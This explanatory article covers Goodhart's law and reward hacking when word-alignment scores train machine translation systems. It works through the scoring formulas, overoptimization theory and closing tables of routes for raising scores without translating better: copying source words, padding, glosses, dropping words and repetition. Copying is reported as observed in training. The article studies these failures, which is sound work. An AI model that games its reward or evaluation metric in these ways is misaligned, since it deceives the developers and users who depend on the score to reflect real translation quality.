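# Goodhart's law and word-alignment scores in the training of translation systems

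## What does a word-alignment score measure, and how can it train a translation system?

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people start optimising for it. Machine translation provides an example small enough to work through by hand. The designers' target is a translation that is faithful to the source and reads well. A computer cannot measure faithfulness directly, so designers use a proxy, which is a score that a program can compute and that usually rises and falls with the target. One proxy is the share of words in the source text that have a counterpart in the translation. It takes little compute and needs no human judge, and researchers have trained translation systems on versions of it since at least 2018. When training raises a proxy in ways that do not serve the target, researchers call the result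 gaming, or reward hacking, though neither term implies that the system intends anything.

A faithful translation carries over the content of the source and adds nothing to it. A translation can fail by omission, when it leaves out source content, or by hallucination, when it contains material with no basis in the source. Annotators often mark the two errors in different texts. Under the scheme in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), they mark an omission only in the source text and an addition only in the translation. The output usually stays fluent despite these errors, so a reader who does not know the source language has no way to notice them.

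There is no sharp line between hallucination and mistranslation, where the system translates a source word wrongly. For *HalOmi*, a benchmark of human-annotated translations, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had annotators ask whether a suspicious word shares a general category of meaning with some source word, whether it has a semantic connection with one, and whether they can think of a reasonable theory linking the two. The word counts as hallucinated only if all three answers are no.

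### How an aligner finds links

A word alignment is a set of links between source words and the target words that translate them, and an aligner is a program that predicts those links. Aligners used to learn from large collections of translated sentences. *SimAlign* (2020) showed that an aligner could work without them by using the internal representations of a multilingual language model. Such a model turns each word in its context into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for words with similar meanings, even in different languages.

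The aligner compares every source word with every target word and fills a grid with the similarities, one row per source word and one column per target word. It then decides which cells count as links. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2026), in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints*, use a strict setting as their baseline, which links two words only if each is the other's best match. A looser setting repeats the search to find more links. Other aligners use a threshold. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, convert the similarities into proportions, once from source to target and once from target to source, and keep a pair only if its proportion exceeds 0.001 in both directions.

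Agreement in both directions matters because a one-way search matches every source word to its nearest neighbour in the translation, even when nothing in the translation corresponds to it. The reverse search removes this false link if the target word is closer to another source word.

The choice of setting changes the score. Wastl and colleagues tried both the strict and the loose setting on pairs of English and Japanese texts, one a human translation of the other. The strict setting recovered 44% of the links that human annotators had marked as certain. The loose setting recovered 53% but also produced more wrong links. A translation's coverage is therefore always relative to a particular aligner and setting.

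### Four scores on one sentence

The German sentence "Der Hund beißt den Mann nicht" has six words, and its correct translation, "The dog does not bite the man", has seven. A good aligner finds six links: Der–The, Hund–dog, beißt–bite, den–the, Mann–man, nicht–not. The English word "does" has no link because German forms the negative without an auxiliary verb.

The coverage score, which statisticians would call recall, is the number of source words with at least one link divided by the total number of source words. *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* (Wu, Nagata and colleagues, 2024) reports it on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the score counts only source words, it can indicate omissions but doesn't directly measure extra material in the translation.

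Alignment F1 fills that gap by adding precision, the share of words in the target text that are linked. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and it drops sharply if either one is low. Liu and colleagues use it so that missing words lower recall and surplus words lower precision. They divide the number of links by the number of words in each text, which gives the same result as counting linked words as long as no word has more than one link.

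The Coverage Difference Ratio, or CDR, needs a reference translation, meaning a human translation of the same source. Kong, Tu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Machine Translation with Adequacy-Oriented Learning*, define it as

CDR = 1 − |C_ref \ C_gen| / |C_ref|

where C_ref is the set of source words that the reference covers, C_gen is the set that the system's output covers, and C_ref \ C_gen is what remains of C_ref after removing everything in C_gen. Their worked example is a Chinese sentence about a 26-year-old driver, trapped in his car and then rescued by firefighters. The system's English stops at "trapped inside the vehicle". The reference covers seven source words and the output only four of them, so the CDR is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57.

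Kong and colleagues took their links from the translation model's own attention weights instead of a separate aligner. These weights set how heavily the model draws on each source word as it produces each word of output. They linked each target word only to the source word with the highest weight. To get links for the human translation, they made the model produce that translation word by word and recorded the weights.

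Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use a narrower score in *TAT-R1*, a translation system for text full of technical terms. They reason that competent translators vary much less in how they render nouns than in sentence structure and conjunctions. So they align the source once with the reference and once with the output, keep only links that start from a noun, and count the links that appear in both alignments. They divide that count by the length of the source plus the length of the output, including the output length to keep the model from padding its translations.

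For the German example, suppose that the reference is identical to the output.

| Score | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (recall) | 6 linked source words out of 6 | 1.00 |
| Alignment F1 | precision 6/7, recall 6/6 | 0.92 |
| CDR | 1 − 0/6 | 1.00 |
| TAT-R1 noun-link reward | links for Hund and Mann, 2 / (6 + 7) | 0.15 |

The translation has no errors, yet two of the scores are below 1. F1 loses eight points because of "does", which English grammar requires. The noun-link reward is on a different scale. Its numerator counts only nouns and its denominator counts all words, so a seven-word translation of this sentence can score at most 2/13. The reward can rank several outputs for one source but cannot grade a single translation in isolation.

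If the example is translated from English into German instead, "does" is on the source side, and coverage of an equally perfect translation drops to 6/7, or 0.86. CDR stays at 1.00 because the reference also leaves "does" without a link, so the formula doesn't require the output to cover it. Kong and colleagues took the reference's covered words as their baseline for this reason. However, CDR works only where someone has already translated the text, whereas coverage and F1 need only the source and the output.

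### From a score to a trained system

A word-alignment score affects a translation model only when it influences the model's parameters. Developers can use the score to choose preference pairs, to reward outputs in reinforcement learning, or to select which outputs and data to keep.

A preference pair is a better and a worse translation of the same source sentence. Wu and colleagues built theirs automatically with a method they call WAP. For each source sentence, they gathered a translation from ChatGPT, another from DeepL (or Google Translate for Icelandic), and the human translation already in the training data. They scored all three with WSPAlign, a trained aligner, and labeled the translation with the highest coverage as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected. They dropped pairs whose coverage differed by less than five points and pairs whose meanings were almost identical. After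 all filtering, 20,074 pairs remained for training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then works with two copies of the translation model, one frozen and one that learns. For the chosen translation, the algorithm divides the probability that the learning copy gives it by the probability that the frozen copy gives it. Call that ratio r_w, and the same ratio for the rejected translation r_l. Training lowers the loss

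−log σ(β log r_w − β log r_l)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how strongly the gap between the ratios counts. At the outset the copies are identical, both ratios equal 1, and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. Suppose that the learning copy comes to find the chosen translation twice as probable as before and the rejected one half as probable. With β set to 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

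This recipe uses coverage only to rank the two translations in each pair, so a gap of six points influences training as much as a gap of sixty. The aligner does all its scoring before training begins, so it never scores the translations the model produces as it learns.

In reinforcement learning, the model translates a sentence, the aligner scores the translation, and the algorithm makes that translation more probable in proportion to its score, called the reward. The updated model then translates the next sentence. Kong and colleagues did this with CDR in two versions. The plain version used CDR itself as the reward. The smoothed version used predictions from a second network that learned to predict CDR, because raw CDR jumps with small changes in coverage. In both versions, half of the training batches, picked at random, trained the model to imitate human translations in the ordinary way.

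More recent systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several translations of the same source. Li and colleagues generate 16 translations per source, and Liu and colleagues generate 8. Each translation receives a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the translation's advantage, which is positive if the reward is above average and negative if it is below. Training makes translations with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. To keep training stable, GRPO caps how much any one update can gain by shifting an output's probability, and it penalises drift from the starting model. The reward in both systems is a sum that includes an alignment score. Li and colleagues add theirs to COMET, a learned translation metric. Liu and colleagues, in a method named WALAR,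 add theirs to a quality-estimation metric, which scores a translation from the source alone. They added the alignment score because training on the quality-estimation metric by itself led to gaming.

The simplest way to use a score is to select translations with it, which changes the training data but not the training method. For one comparison system, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest combined reward, and trained a model to imitate it. Wu and colleagues likewise trained a variant on only their chosen translations, with no rejected ones for contrast. A designer can also skip training and have the system draft several translations each time it is used, then deliver the one with the highest score. This still optimises the score, because the best of 32 drafts will on average score higher than a random draft, whatever the reason for its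 high score.

### How well the scores track faithfulness before anyone optimises them

Coverage can be useful for training a translation system only because it is related to faithfulness. The relationship is reasonably strong for omissions, but for hallucinations it depends heavily on the aligner.

Most of the evidence comes from HalOmi, a dataset of 2,865 translations in 18 language directions, all produced by the smallest version of Meta's multilingual system NLLB-200. Because the system seldom omits or hallucinates on clean text, Dale and colleagues added noisier material, such as comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and oversampled translations that existing detectors had flagged. Professional translators then graded each error by how many words it affected: one or two, at least three but not all, or all except perhaps one or two. Even after these steps to find more errors, hallucinations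 appeared in as few as 3% of translations in some directions, while omissions appeared in at least 17% in every direction.

Wu and colleagues ran their aligner over this benchmark before training anything. Translations free of error tended to have high coverage, those that annotators had labelled as full hallucinations or full omissions were more likely to have extremely low coverage, and the intermediate grades fell in between. The result comes as plotted distributions, without a correlation coefficient for the aligner. (The correlations of 0.60 and 0.57 that the paper also reports belong to GPT-4, which the researchers asked to estimate a coverage percentage.)

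The agreement is also a little easier to obtain than it looks, because coverage is a count of words and HalOmi grades severity by the number of words affected, as Dale and colleagues acknowledge. Dropping "nicht" from the German sentence above reverses its meaning but counts as an omission of the mildest grade.

Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2024), in *OTTAWA*, tested how well several aligners detect translation errors, using the share of words left unlinked. Unlinked source words suggest omission, and unlinked target words suggest hallucination. The test measured how often a worse translation had a larger share of unlinked words than a better one. On this scale, known as ROC AUC, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. SimAlign scored 66 for omissions and 51 for hallucinations, so it was almost useless for detecting hallucinations. The paper's own aligner, OTTAWA, scored 79 for both.

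Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to an assumption built into ordinary aligners, that the translation is correct and most words therefore have a partner. If a system writes "dog" where the source has "cat", such an aligner links the two because it has no better match. OTTAWA adds an artificial "null" word to each sentence and lets any word link to it when the real candidates are all poor. The explanation of the mechanism is convincing, but the example is slightly off, because under HalOmi's three questions "dog" for "cat" would be a mistranslation, since both are animals. The problem affects omissions less. In HalOmi, omissions are often translations that stop early, and once the translated words are linked to their proper partners, the untranslated part of the source has nothing left to link to.

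An aligner's results on standard alignment tests do not reveal any of this. Across six such tests, the error rates of SimAlign and OTTAWA differ by at most five percentage points. The tests consist of clean human translations, where null links hardly matter. Published accuracy is therefore the wrong criterion for choosing an aligner for training.

The main evidence for CDR is its correlation with human ratings of adequacy, the field's usual word for faithfulness. Kong and colleagues picked 100 Chinese sentences at random and had two people rate the English translations on a scale from 1 to 5. CDR correlated with the ratings at 0.64, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.51 to 0.74 if the figure rests on 100 independent points. This makes CDR a useful signal, but it accounts for only about two fifths of the variation in human judgement. The correlation is also not a clean measurement from before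 optimisation, because two of the four systems whose output was rated had trained on CDR, and Kong and colleagues do not specify which outputs went into the correlation.

The attention-based links are another weakness. Dale and colleagues tested a detector that looks for abnormal attention patterns and found it close to chance on hallucinations, although it did respond to omissions. Huang and colleagues report scores of 53 for hallucinations and 70 for omissions. The omission score is the relevant one because CDR counts only missing source words. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that attention can differ considerably from true word alignment, and they give this as another reason for the smoothing network.

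The most recent test, by Wastl and colleagues, uses errors that were not specially sought out. They come from the output of systems entered in WMT24, the 2024 round of the field's main annual competition, in which professional translators had marked omissions and additions. Wastl and colleagues scored each word by how poor its best match in the other text was. This continuous score uses the same grid of similarities as an aligner but does not count links. On short segments, the ROC AUC for omissions was 0.76 to 0.80 in Japanese–Chinese and 0.86 to 0.87 in English–German, depending on how they restricted the search. The results for additions were similar, at 0.77 to 0.78 and 0.88 to 0.89. Matching whole documents with no restriction on the search lowered the omission figures to 0.73 and 0.83, because long texts repeat words and offer many plausible false matches. Restricting the search to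 regions of similar meaning raised them to 0.79 and 0.87.

### Why the signal is noisy

An AUC of 0.87 means that a randomly chosen omitted word gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen translated word 87% of the time. However, omissions were rare in the WMT24 data, making up 0.2% of the characters in one language pair and 1.1% in the other.

Suppose a detector catches 80% of omitted words and wrongly flags 20% of the others, which is about what an AUC in that region allows. In 10,000 words with 1.1% omitted, it catches 88 omissions and raises 1,978 false alarms, or about 22 for each omission caught. If only 0.2% are omitted, the ratio is about 125 to one. A coverage score adds up word-level results like these over a sentence, so when two decent translations of the same sentence differ in coverage, the difference is most likely due to something other than an omission.

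Grammar is often the cause. In *Dynamic Past and Future for Neural Machine Translation*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) designed a model that sorts source words into those already translated and those still to come. They found they needed an extra group for words that belong to neither, such as the English "the", which has no counterpart in Chinese. In their Chinese-to-English tests, removing that group lowered BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, by 0.35 points. Auxiliary verbs behave like "does" in the example above. Idioms are harder to align, because whole phrases correspond while their words do not. The German "Ich verstehe nur Bahnhof" (literally "I understand only train station") means the same as the English "It's all Greek to me", but apart from the pronoun, an aligner has little to link.

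The aligner also makes errors, and these depend on the languages. In the strict setting described earlier, with embeddings from a model trained on translated sentences, Wastl and colleagues' baseline recovered 95% of the certain links in English–French text and 44% in English–Japanese. Both sets of text were sound human translations. A threshold that flags poor translations in English–French would therefore flag nearly all English–Japanese translations, including good ones.

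The human labels are not fully reliable either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that two rounds of human annotation had an agreement score of only 0.36 on the location of omissions, where 1 is complete agreement. Four large language models agreed with the human annotators even less, with scores from 0.06 to 0.30. Some of the apparent error in any coverage score is therefore disagreement among people about what counts as left out.

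In WAP, Wu and colleagues sorted candidate translations by coverage. Most of the chosen translations came from ChatGPT, and a large portion of the human translations were rejected. They took this as a sign that human translations have quality problems too, which is true and which other researchers had argued earlier. But a human translator who rephrases a sentence freely also leaves more words without an obvious partner, so coverage cannot distinguish careless translation from skilful free translation.

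The training methods do not filter out such noise, and some magnify it. In a 20-word sentence, one unlinked article shifts coverage by five points, just enough to pass the filter that Wu and colleagues set for their preference pairs. GRPO is even more sensitive. If coverage is the only reward and four outputs cover 100, 90, 90 and 80 words of a 100-word passage, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Four outputs that cover 92, 91, 91 and 90 words get the same advantages, although the best and worst differ by only two words, quite possibly both articles. When the reward contains other terms, as in TAT-R1 and WALAR, those terms also affect the spread of rewards in the group and can make differences this small matter little, unless the outputs score nearly the same on the other terms.

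## Why can a score that tracks quality stop tracking it under optimisation?

Noise makes coverage a weaker guide to quality, but it alone cannot explain how training on the score could make translations worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the statistical link between a proxy and its target. These ways often occur together.

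Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy is the target plus noise. Selecting high scores favours both quality and noise that raises the score, so the top-scoring candidate is usually worse than its score suggests. Among several equally good translations of a sentence, the one with the highest coverage may rank first because the aligner happened to link an article such as "the".

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches scores that were rare when people checked the proxy against the target. The proxy may be a simplification that works only over the usual range, or the process that produces the scores may change beyond some point. For example, when coverage is low, a rise usually means that the system has left out less. Once the translation includes all the content, the only source words still without a link are ones like "does", which have no counterpart in a good translation,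 so coverage can rise further only if those words are linked too.

Causal Goodhart occurs when acting on a system changes how the proxy relates to the target. In ordinary translations, high coverage and high quality both result from the translator understanding the whole source and rendering it. A system that appends a word-by-word gloss raises its coverage without understanding or rendering the source any better, so quality doesn't improve.

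Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story of colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras to kill. A translation agency paid by coverage could similarly add words it knows the client's aligner will link.

### What noise alone can do

The regressional effect is easy to calculate if score and quality are jointly normal, meaning that both follow bell curves and one rises in a straight line with the other. The expected quality of an output is then its score times the correlation, with both score and quality measured in standard deviations from the average. Kong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between CDR and human ratings. With that correlation, an output that scores 2 standard deviations above average has an expected quality 1.28 standard deviations above average, and about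 one in twenty such outputs is below average in quality.

The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A system that drafts 16 translations and delivers the one with the best score therefore gains an average of 1.77 standard deviations in score and 1.13 in quality. With 32 drafts, the gains are 2.07 and 1.32.

These gains are probably overestimated. Kong and colleagues calculated their correlation across different sentences, some harder to translate than others, whereas a system choosing among drafts compares translations of the same sentence. If the correlation within a sentence were only 0.3, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would gain 0.53 on quality.

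Still, any positive correlation yields a gain. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this for a score s that is the sum of quality X and independent noise Z, both normal with an average of zero:

E[X | X + Z = s] = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction lies between 0 and 1. More noise makes it smaller but never negative, so expected quality still rises with the score at every level, but more slowly. If quality falls as the score rises, the cause must be something other than independent normal noise.

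*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest variant to overcome, because Bayes' theorem gives the right discount for a high score. The discount corrects the designer's expectations, but the same draft still ranks first if all the drafts' scores are equally noisy.

Coverage fits the normal model only roughly, because it changes in steps of one word and cannot exceed 100%, and good translations cluster just below that limit. The figure of 1.13 is reasonable for moderate selection in the middle of the range, but a linear relationship cannot continue past 100%.

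### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a large reward model, a network that scores answers to prompts, and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by choosing the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning.

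They tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one takes outputs of the new model, works out how many times more probable each has become, and averages the logarithms. For the best of n drafts it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 for 16 drafts. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed two curves:

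Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it erodes. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak, and training past the peak is overoptimisation. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 drafts.

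Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula describes averages, though, and single prompts can behave differently. When a model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the answer the proxy rated highest out of 10 was a sponge, with a true reward of 0.48. The top-rated answer out of 100 was about a tornado. The proxy rated it much higher than the sponge, but its true reward was −0.34. The top-rated answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a true reward of 0.55.

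Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation moves the outputs away from those the proxy was trained on. This is an interpretation, but it fits their finding that β shrinks as the proxy gets larger. They also tried a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model drifts from its starting point. This had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting model. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

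*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits models trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. WAP uses DPO, which trains models this way, so training without a reward model does not protect against overoptimisation. KL divergence alone, however, is not enough to locate the point where the true reward peaks. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which tested a training objective without a penalty for drift, a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimised severely at KL values that caused no immediate collapse in a smaller and a larger model.

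*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as selection gets stronger, depending on the proxy: it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The abstract calls a rise followed by a fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, but the paper's four cases include a steady rise.

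*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also accounts for the amount of training data. If true rewards are normally distributed and the proxy learns from M comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. The predicted dependence on M closely fitted the results of tests that used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, however, log M without the square root fitted almost as well.

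The part of this law about data does not apply to coverage, because an aligner that does not learn from preferences has no M to increase. The part about drift applies if quality is roughly normally distributed among the starting model's outputs. In that case, no policy at distance K can raise quality by more than √(2K) standard deviations, whatever the proxy. At the distance of best-of-16, the limit is 1.92 standard deviations, while a proxy with a correlation of 0.64 with quality would raise it by 1.13.

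Only the general shape of Gao and colleagues' curves carries over to word-alignment scores. Their values of α and β come from learned reward models, and their formulas imply that quality can fall without limit, which is impossible on a rating scale from 1 to 5. A larger reward model lowers β, which suggests only by analogy that a better aligner might too.

A broader theoretical argument also favours moderate optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' Law: however little information a proxy is allowed to carry about the target, some proxy will improve on current performance if the optimiser's capabilities are limited enough. A sufficiently capable optimiser does harm with the same limited information. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, not that coverage is one.

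### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows how much it would take for a proxy to stay reliable however strongly training optimises it. The paper compares policies, which for a translation system are the probabilities it gives to each possible translation. A proxy is hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the target.

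Optimising a score can lower quality even if the score ranks every translation correctly. Suppose a sentence has three possible translations, with coverage of 100, 90 and 80 and quality of 4.0, 3.9 and 2.0. One policy always gives the middle translation, averaging 90 on coverage and 3.9 on quality. Another gives the best translation 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time, averaging 91 on coverage and 3.1 on quality. Training that moves from the first policy to the second therefore lowers average quality while raising average coverage.

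Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. If the available policies include a region in which every small change of probabilities is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the target does, or if one of the two treats all policies as equal. Their abstract includes only the second exception. The result holds because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum, and unless two weighted sums increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not help, because they still include such a region.

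More proxies can be unhackable when the policies form a finite list. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean or skip each of three equally important rooms. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, although it ignores the kitchen. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite list has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the target. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that proof. The condition excludes only degenerate lists. The paper also derives the result about regions from a more general theory.

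None of this depends on whether the score has an upper limit. The theorem about regions may not apply to a real translation network, because the network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts and so cannot make every small change to their probabilities. But coverage can fail as a measure of quality even where the theorem doesn't apply. The literal "I understand only train station" covers more of the German idiom than "It's all Greek to me" but is a worse translation, so a system that always chose the first would score higher on coverage than a better system.

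Skalse and colleagues admit that hackability is a strict criterion and "far from a guarantee of hacking". A score is hackable if some change to the system would raise the score while lowering quality, whether or not training would ever make that change.

### Can a penalty for drift prevent the damage?

Systems such as WALAR and TAT-R1 use GRPO, which penalises drift from the starting model. The penalty is meant to keep the model close enough to its starting point that the proxy remains accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such a penalty can fail when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows.

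Suppose the chance that the score overstates quality by more than t is 1/t³. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A model that produces them once in a thousand outputs raises its average score by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.013. If it instead produces errors above a million once in a million outputs, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence is below 0.00003. The model can thus earn a large reward with almost no penalty, while nearly all its outputs stay unchanged and average quality does not improve.

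*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a related result without a penalty. Normally distributed error in the score produces only a weak effect, but if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

This danger does not apply to coverage, because a score between 0 and 1 has no extreme values. Kwa and colleagues name a bounded reward as one way to prevent the problem. But when a system adds coverage to a learned metric, the sum is bounded only if the learned metric is bounded too.

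Their reassuring theorem doesn't apply here either. In that theorem, quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. But the score has a ceiling of 1, which makes independence impossible. If a translation deserves a coverage score of 0.98, the aligner's score can be at most 0.02 too high, but for one that deserves 0.60, it can be 0.40 too high.

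When a score's error depends on quality, optimising the score can lower quality even if the error averages zero. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except for outputs within one standard deviation of average quality, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. Outputs that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are middling outputs with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and quality also explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, since the reward models that Kwa's group tested showed no clear heavy tails.

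Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a reward an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the starting model's outputs. Designers can check this correlation. The paper defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that takes the true reward below the starting model's level. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, overoptimisation begins when the true reward peaks at d = α/2β, while hacking begins only at d = α/β.

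From the correlation alone they derive a guarantee, with both gains in standard deviations:

quality gain ≥ (1/r) × (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

The chi-squared divergence χ² is another measure of drift. It is one less than the average ratio of new to old probability across the new model's outputs. For the best of n drafts, it is n²/(2n − 1) − 1 if no scores tie. The table compares the guarantee with the regressional calculation for normally distributed scores and r = 0.64.

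| Drafts | Score gain | Quality gain if jointly normal | Quality gain guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.13 | −0.48 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.32 | −1.46 |

With up to 8 drafts, the correlation alone guarantees some improvement. With 16, a loss is possible, though the formula does not predict one. Any improvement the formula predicts beyond that point depends on assuming that the straight-line relationship continues.

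The guarantee applies to coverage better than the other results do, because it does not assume normal distributions and still holds when the score has an upper limit. Its weakness is that it depends on r, which designers must measure on the starting model's own outputs. Kong and colleagues' value of 0.64 is only a stand-in, because it may be based partly on outputs from systems already trained on CDR.

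Laidlaw and colleagues also argue for penalising χ² instead of KL. If an output becomes a thousand times more probable, its KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio, about 7, while its χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself. In their language-model experiment, where a larger reward model again supplied the true reward, training without a penalty lowered the score from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation among training runs with KL.

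### What the ceiling changes

Coverage cannot exceed 100%, which limits how far selecting for it can shift the output. Suppose the starting model covers every word of a sentence in 5% of its drafts. With enough drafts, several will have full coverage, and a system that breaks ties at random will pick one of those. As the number of drafts grows, the KL divergence from the starting model levels off at log 20, or 3.0, and quality levels off at the average for the starting model's full-coverage translations. Reinforcement learning approaches the same limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided training finds the best policy.

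The eventual result of optimising only coverage therefore depends on whether full-coverage translations are better than typical ones. Wu and colleagues found that error-free translations tend to have high coverage, but this does not settle the question, because high coverage can still fall short of full coverage. For example, the correct German translation of "The dog does not bite the man" covers 86% of the source words. It contains nothing that the aligner will link to "does", so a system must choose a different translation to reach 100%.

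Reinforcement learning without a penalty is less predictable. It can settle on any text with full coverage, even one that the starting model almost never produced. When coverage is the only reward, the pressure to increase it doesn't ease near the maximum score, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. The pressure stops only when all the translations in a group have the same score.

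## How can a system raise its alignment score without translating better?

Many texts reach full coverage without being good translations. The table below shows scores for six outputs for "Der Hund beißt den Mann nicht". The correct translation, "The dog does not bite the man", also serves as the reference. Hand-assigned links keep aligner errors out of the comparison. Each German word links to the word that translates it, wherever that word appears in the output. A copied word links to its original, and an invented word has no link. CDR uses the same links here instead of attention weights.

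| Output | Coverage | F1 | CDR | Noun-link reward (TAT-R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: "The dog does not bite the man" | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.154 |
| Reversed roles: "The man does not bite the dog" | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.154 |
| Lost negation: "The dog bites the man" | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.182 |
| Word-for-word gloss: "The dog bites the man not" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Copy: "Der Hund beißt den Mann nicht" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
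| Correct version plus "because it ate three sausages earlier that morning" | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.095 |

The correct translation is not alone in first place in any column. On coverage, it ties with four other outputs, including the copy and the one that adds sausages. The CDR values are the same as the coverage values because the reference covers all six German words.

F1 lowers the score of the output with invented words, but it ranks the gloss and the copy above the correct translation, which loses points for "does". The version without the negation scores only 0.014 below the correct one, because it drops "does" along with "not", which lowers its recall but raises its precision to 1. In WALAR, Liu and colleagues multiply F1 by 20 and add it to a quality-estimation score that runs from −25 to 0. The gloss therefore gets 1.5 more points from F1 than the correct translation does, and the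 correct translation scores higher overall only if the quality-estimation metric penalizes the gloss's bad grammar by more than that.

The translation that loses the negation gets the highest noun-link reward. The reward's denominator includes the length of the output, and dropping "does" and "not" shortens the output without removing a noun. The two words "dog man" would score even higher, at 2/8 or 0.25, the maximum for this sentence. Li and colleagues add the noun-link reward to COMET with equal weight, so the correct translation still scores higher overall than the one without the negation if its COMET score is at least 0.03 higher. Dropping words helps less in longer texts. With 30 words on each side and eight noun links, leaving out two words without losing a link raises the reward by less than 0.005.

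### Which routes have researchers seen?

The next table lists the ways to score well without translating well. "Observed" means that researchers reported the behaviour in a system they had trained, and "guarded against" means that they designed the score or the data to prevent it. The others follow from the formulas alone.

| Route | Scores affected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copying source words or mixing languages | Coverage, F1, CDR | Observed in training by Liu and colleagues; guarded against by Wu and colleagues |
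| Over-literal wording | F1, noun-link reward | Derived from the formula only |
| Padding with invented words | Coverage, CDR | Guarded against by Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues |
| Repeating the whole translation | F1 when it counts links | Derived from the formula only; observed in training on a different metric |
| Dropping words other than nouns | Noun-link reward | Derived from the formula only |
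| Listing alternative renderings | Both TAT-R1 word rewards, F1 when it counts links | Derived from the formula only |
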